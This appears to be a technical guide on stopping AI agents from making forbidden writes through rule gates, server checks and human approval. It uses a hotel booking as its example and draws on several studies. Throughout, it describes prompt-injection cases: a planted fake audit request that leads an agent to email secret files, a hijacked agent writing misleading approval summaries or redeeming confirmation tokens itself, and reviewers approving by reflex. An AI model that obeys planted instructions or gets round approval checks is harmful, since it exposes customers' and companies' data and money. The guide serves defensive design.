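| PolicyGuide | A model that follows a flowchart | GPT-5.4 | Airline | 64.0% | 77.5% |
| LEANGUARD with hints | Proved rules on data and history | Five Qwen models | All three | 72.7% | 70.9% |

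All of these models are weaker than the leading ones of late 2026, and the Qwen and Gemma agents are far weaker. A gate raises the success rate only when the agent would otherwise have attempted forbidden writes, so current models probably gain less. Palumbo and colleagues' results fit this. FORGE refused at least one call in 33 of the 150 airline combinations of task and model. The success rate rose by 31 points in those 33, which accounted for almost all of the overall gain. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, which had the highest success rate of the three models without FORGE, went from 82.5% to 81.0% with it. A gate is still useful with better models because it refuses forbidden writes even when a dishonest customer or a planted message has persuaded the agent to attempt them.

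### The service, a gateway or the model's instructions

Developers disagree about whether to put business rules in the service that owns the data, in a gateway between the agent and its tools, or in the model's instructions.

Instructions take the least work to add and can cover every rule, including those about tone or about offering insurance. A strong model also follows them most of the time. With only the policy in its instructions, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 88.4% of retail attempts. An agent that knows the rules can also explain them to a customer instead of learning them only when a call is refused. This is presumably why the experiments with gates also kept the policy in the instructions.

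Following the rules most of the time isn't enough when an agent issues refunds. With instructions alone, GPT-5.2 completed only 34% of the airline tasks in all four attempts, compared with 62% with FORGE. Instructions are weakest against someone who wants the rule broken. Palumbo and colleagues told a GPT-4.1-mini agent not to leak data, then planted a fake audit request in a document it had to summarise. The agent emailed top-secret files to the attacker in all five trials, but in none when FORGE enforced the rule. GPT-4.1-mini is an old, small model, and newer ones resist such attacks better, but they can still fail to follow an instruction.

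A gateway suits a company that can't change the service, for example because another company runs it. One gateway can cover many tools, have access to the conversation, and apply rules to AI agents without applying them to people. The airline may want to let its supervisors, but not its AI agents, cancel a trip as a goodwill gesture. But a gateway protects only the calls that pass through it. Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge that FORGE can't stop code that opens its own network connection, and Sankar and colleagues' guarantee depends on every call with consequences reaching their gate. A gateway that reads a booking, approves a change and forwards it also reopens the gap between check and write, unless the forwarded call carries a version check. The gateway also holds a second copy of the company's rules, which somebody has to update when the policy changes.

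The service can check a rule against the authoritative record, in the same transaction as the save, for every caller. τ²-bench contains a natural comparison, because its retail tools refuse some forbidden operations themselves. In the benchmark's recorded retail conversations, Zhang and colleagues found no model that had repeated a once-only operation on the same order, so they saw no use for their gate there. The retail violations that Yu and colleagues found were mostly about confirmation, which those tools can't check.

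Relying on the service has drawbacks because it receives only the finished call and can't check whether the customer asked for the change or agreed to it. Its rules also apply to staff, although it can exempt them if agents have their own identities, as described earlier.

The evidence favours enforcing each rule in a program that can get the facts for itself. The hotel's limits on refunds and cancellations depend on stored data, so they belong in the booking system, whether or not an agent ever calls it. If another company runs that system and won't add them, a gateway is the next best place. Only the application running the chat can record whether Okafor agreed to a change, ideally from a button that Okafor presses rather than from the model's account of the conversation.

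## Asking a person to approve a change

Some bad writes pass every check described so far, such as the one that moves Okafor's stay to 21 December instead of the 12th. Only Okafor can confirm which date is right. If a planted email makes a receptionist's assistant lower a price, only the receptionist can confirm that nobody wanted the discount.

A person should decide on writes that the rules permit when the only doubt is about their purpose. A refund larger than the payment should fail even if someone approves it, and asking for approval would only give a tired receptionist the chance to say yes. Approval should never add rights, because otherwise Okafor could get a price of 1 just by confirming it. The server still has to check the change against the approver's own permissions.

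### What the approval has to cover

Suppose the application asks Okafor, "Allow update_booking?" Saying yes would approve whatever values the model puts in the call. Showing the agent's own summary is little better, since the model could write "Move your stay to 12 December" above a call that contains the 21st, and a hijacked model could deliberately write a harmless-looking summary. Showing the exact arguments is more reliable, but a full-record write has seven of them, and Okafor would have to compare each with the old booking from memory. With the server-side diff, Okafor reads only one line, "Arrival: 10 December → 21 December".

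Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, measured how much the display matters. They had 80 volunteers review 12 requests each from a simulated agent, half of which broke a restriction that the user had set. In one example, the user allows the agent to send an auditor summary totals only. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and then asks to send that file to the auditor, which looks harmless unless the reviewer connects the two steps. Each group of 20 people used a different display:

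| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Also the user's restriction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with their combined effect in one statement | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

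Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more facts. The difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. Even with the best display, reviewers approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests.

A good display is no use if the server can then save something else. The approval should hold only for a named approver, one record at one version, and the exact changes

*C = { (f, s[f], r[f]) : f ∈ D(s, r) }*

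that is, each changed field with its old and new values. It should also expire, and work only once.

Even an exact approval can go out of date. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an application that approves marking invoice 4711 as paid, after which someone blocklists the vendor. Checking only the invoice's version number would miss this, because the invoice hasn't changed. The paper's system, EffectMatch, ties each approval to the current state of the whole task. It also catches side effects, such as a database trigger that adds a notification nobody approved. It runs the write in a transaction, compares the actual changes with the approved ones, and rolls everything back if they differ. In tests on 206 public business tasks, it allowed every correct execution and blocked every incorrect one.

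Adding a guest to the hotel booking also makes the server recalculate the price. The server should do this before it prepares the prompt, so that Okafor can approve the new price along with the third guest.

### Pimcore's stored proposals

Pimcore makes software for managing product data and web content. Pimcore's *HITL Proposals* (the initials stand for "human in the loop") describes how its agents change records:

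1. The agent calls a tool such as `propose_data_object_update` with the new values.
2. The server validates them in a dry run, which writes nothing. It stores the validated change and returns only a `proposalId` to the model.
3. Pimcore's interface opens a review card automatically and loads the stored change from the server. The user can open a view with the current values on the left and the proposed ones on the right.
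4. The user approves the change, rejects it or asks for a revision, which sends the agent back to the first step.
5. After an approval, the server loads the stored change, checks the permissions again, compares the record's modification date with the one it stored, and saves.

The hotel could write the last step like this:

```python
def approve(session, proposal_id):      # called by the Approve button
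    p = verify_login(session)
    with database.transaction():
        c = database.load_for_update("proposals", proposal_id)
        if (c is None or c["approver"] != p.name
                or c["state"] != "pending" or now() > c["expires"]):
            raise PermissionError("No such proposal")
        s = database.load_for_update("bookings", c["booking_id"])
        if s is None or s["version"] != c["version"]:
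            raise ValueError("The booking changed after the proposal")
        if not may_edit(p, s) or not c["changes"].keys() <= editable_fields(p, s):
            raise PermissionError("You may not make this change")
        new = {**s, **c["changes"], "version": s["version"] + 1}
        check_rules(s, new)
        database.save("bookings", new)
        database.set_state("proposals", proposal_id, "applied")
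```

The function takes no booking values from the request, so neither the model nor the browser can alter the change after the review. Okafor's login must stay separate from the agent's token, or the agent could call `approve` itself.

In Pimcore's design, the model writes the values only once, because models can lose escape characters, invent fields or drop data when they rewrite complex structures. If the model had to send the change again after approval, the saved version could differ from the one the user reviewed. The model can still write the wrong date, 21 December, but that date then appears in the change the user reviews. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) proposes a similar design for tools in general, which saves the complete call and resumes from the saved copy after approval.

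Pimcore's weak point is the review card. It has an Approve button next to "View changes", so a user can approve without opening the comparison, and the card's caption may be a summary that the agent wrote. When there are several proposals, the user gets a table of records with a button to approve all the selected ones. Showing the changed values on the card would fix much of this, at least for small changes. Pimcore also offers direct-write tools that skip the proposal, and the administrator decides which kind of tool each agent gets.

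### Confirming through someone else's client

Pimcore shows the Approve button on its own screen. Most MCP servers have no screen of their own, so they have to ask for approval through whatever client the user runs.

Zscaler, a cloud security company, requires confirmation for every delete on its MCP server. Zscaler's *Write Operations* describes two methods. In the fallback method, the agent calls the delete tool and receives a warning and a token instead of a deletion. The agent is supposed to show the warning to a person and, if the person agrees, repeat the call with the token. The server computes the token roughly as

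*t = HMAC(k, tool, arguments, expiry, nonce)*

where HMAC is a fingerprint that only the holder of the secret key *k* can produce, and the nonce is a value that the server generates afresh for each token. By default the token lasts 300 seconds, and it works once. Changing any argument invalidates it, so an agent can't use an approval for segment 123 to delete segment 124.

The token prevents forgery and reuse, but it doesn't prove that a person approved anything. Zscaler warns that a hijacked agent also receives the token and can redeem it in the same turn. Zscaler therefore prefers to have its server use elicitation, MCP's way of asking the user a question through the client. The client shows the resource's name with the choices "delete" and "cancel", then returns the answer in a field separate from the arguments the model writes. Since July 2026, according to Model Context Protocol's *Multi-round-trip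 requests*, the server has answered the tool call with a list of what it still needs and an opaque token, which the client sends back.

Zscaler's server requires confirmation only for deletes. Once an operator has allowed an update tool, the agent can use it without a prompt from the server, so this design wouldn't stop a bad price change.

Actian, a database company, asks about every write. According to Actian's *Write Support*, its MCP server first decides which tools to offer when a client connects. It offers the write tools only if an administrator has turned writes on and the client can display prompts. It then checks each call in turn:

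- Writes must still be on.
- If the server uses authentication, the caller's token must carry the `mcp:write` scope.
- A person must confirm within 60 seconds, and silence counts as a refusal.

Each update must also carry a version check, in an argument called `expectedVersion`.

The model can't change the new values while the server waits for approval, because the server holds the original call, but the prompt doesn't show those values to the person. In Actian's tool reference, the prompt reads "You are about to update 2 existing objects" and then notes that the user's request supplied the new values. In practice the model supplied them, and it may have got them wrong. Actian omits the details to keep a batch of 100 readable, so a person would see the same prompt whether the new date was 12 December or 21 December. Field permissions can't make up for this, because anyone with `mcp:write`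 can change any object in the database.

Servers also differ in what they do when a client can't ask a person for approval. Actian withholds the write tools, and Zscaler falls back on its token. Couchbase's *Elicitation / Confirmation for Tool Calls* says its server runs the tool without confirmation, which is the wrong default for a write. Even a client that supports elicitation may not involve a person, because the developer of a custom client could write code that always accepts.

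Cloudflare, which runs network and security services, decided not to depend on client prompts for its internal agents. Roe-Meschke and Johnson, in *WriteGuard*, explain that prompts behave differently from client to client and that users can turn them off. WriteGuard, which InfoQ (2026) reported to be in private beta in August, sits in front of the MCP servers and assigns each tool to one of four risk tiers:

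- Read Only, such as viewing a proposed code change.
- Minimal Impact, such as adding a reaction.
- Contained Write, such as posting a comment or updating an issue field.
- Critical, such as merging code or deleting records in bulk.

Merging code at Cloudflare usually triggers a deployment, so the company marked `merge_mr` as Critical and disabled it. If an agent calls it, WriteGuard blocks the call and logs the attempt, and a person does the merge instead. Since there is no approval prompt, nobody can approve the merge by reflex. The drawback is that each tier applies to a whole tool, so the hotel's `update_booking` would have the same tier whether the agent added a guest or issued a refund.

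### Delay and people who approve without reading

Reviewers took about half a minute per decision with the fuller displays in Hossain and colleagues' study, and the wait can be much longer if nobody is watching for the prompt. Actian's server blocks the agent until someone answers or the 60 seconds run out. In *Agent-First Tool API*, the agent carries on with other work and receives the decision later. A long wait also gives other people time to change the record. If they do, the version check will reject the approved change and the reviewer must review a new one.

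The larger problem is what Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue, in which people who see many prompts stop paying close attention to them. Figures in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) suggest that this is common. Users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approved 97% of permission prompts, though most of the requested actions were probably harmless. They rejected 39% of the agent's plans, so they do push back on some requests.

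Anthropic also had a research vendor run a test with 1,053 paid testers. One prompt in each session showed a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's automatic reviewer, a model that checks each action, blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic published these figures to justify making that reviewer the default. The testers weren't risking their own projects, and they probably would have been more careful with their own files, but perhaps not careful enough.

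Hossain and colleagues' reviewers refused 45% of unsafe requests even with the poorest display. This is probably in part because half of the requests they saw were unsafe, which gave them reason to be suspicious. A receptionist who sees one bad change a month has less reason for suspicion and is more like Anthropic's testers.

Reviewers' habits also change over months. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia et al., 2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code that AI agents had submitted to public projects. Between the first and last tenth of each person's reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4% and comments on the code fell by 22%. Approvals of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period. The agents' code may have improved, which would justify some of the rise, but the study didn't measure quality directly. The median wait for a review grew from 3.9 to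 13.5 hours, probably because queues got longer.

Some users stop reviewing changes altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports about agents and files, and found that user review played a part in 105. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the approval prompt showed a command but not its effect. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but it runs whatever the script contains.

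### Asking less often

The hotel can settle most writes before anyone sees a prompt, using the stored record, field permissions and the diff:

| Proposed change to booking 24 | What the server does |
|---|---|
| The assistant resubmits the booking unchanged | Saves nothing and asks nobody |
| Okafor's assistant lowers the price | Refuses, because Okafor may not change that field |
| A receptionist's assistant refunds more than Okafor paid | Refuses, because the change breaks a rule |
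| Okafor's assistant moves the stay | Asks Okafor, showing the old and new dates |
| A receptionist's assistant refunds 100 | Asks the receptionist, showing the amount |

For changes that are easy to reverse, the hotel could save first and show Okafor the change with an undo button. This wouldn't work for a refund, or for a date change if another customer might take the old room in the meantime.

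Hossain and colleagues tested a monitor that decides, without asking a person, whether to block an agent's actions. It recorded where each file's contents came from and blocked any action that broke the user's restriction or that it couldn't assess. With two small models as agents, harmful actions in 120 attacks fell from 52 to 6 for one model and from 58 to 7 for the other. Each agent also completed four fewer of its 120 legitimate runs. Hossain and colleagues suggest that people review the actions the monitor can't assess, instead of having the monitor block them.

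Showing people fewer prompts doesn't guarantee that they will read them. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the task. When participants had to decide on every action, they approved 40.3% of the actions that went beyond the task. About a third approved $12 of travel insurance that nobody had requested.

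Another group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money. This cut the average number of prompts from 18.0 to 10.9, but the share of excessive actions the group blocked was about 20 percentage points lower. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, and they approved two thirds of the excessive actions that reached them. Yan recruited some of this group later, without random assignment, so the size of the gap is uncertain. But people had approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went through. The hotel should therefore write the "never" rules itself wherever it already knows an action should be refused, instead of leaving Okafor or a receptionist to decide each case.
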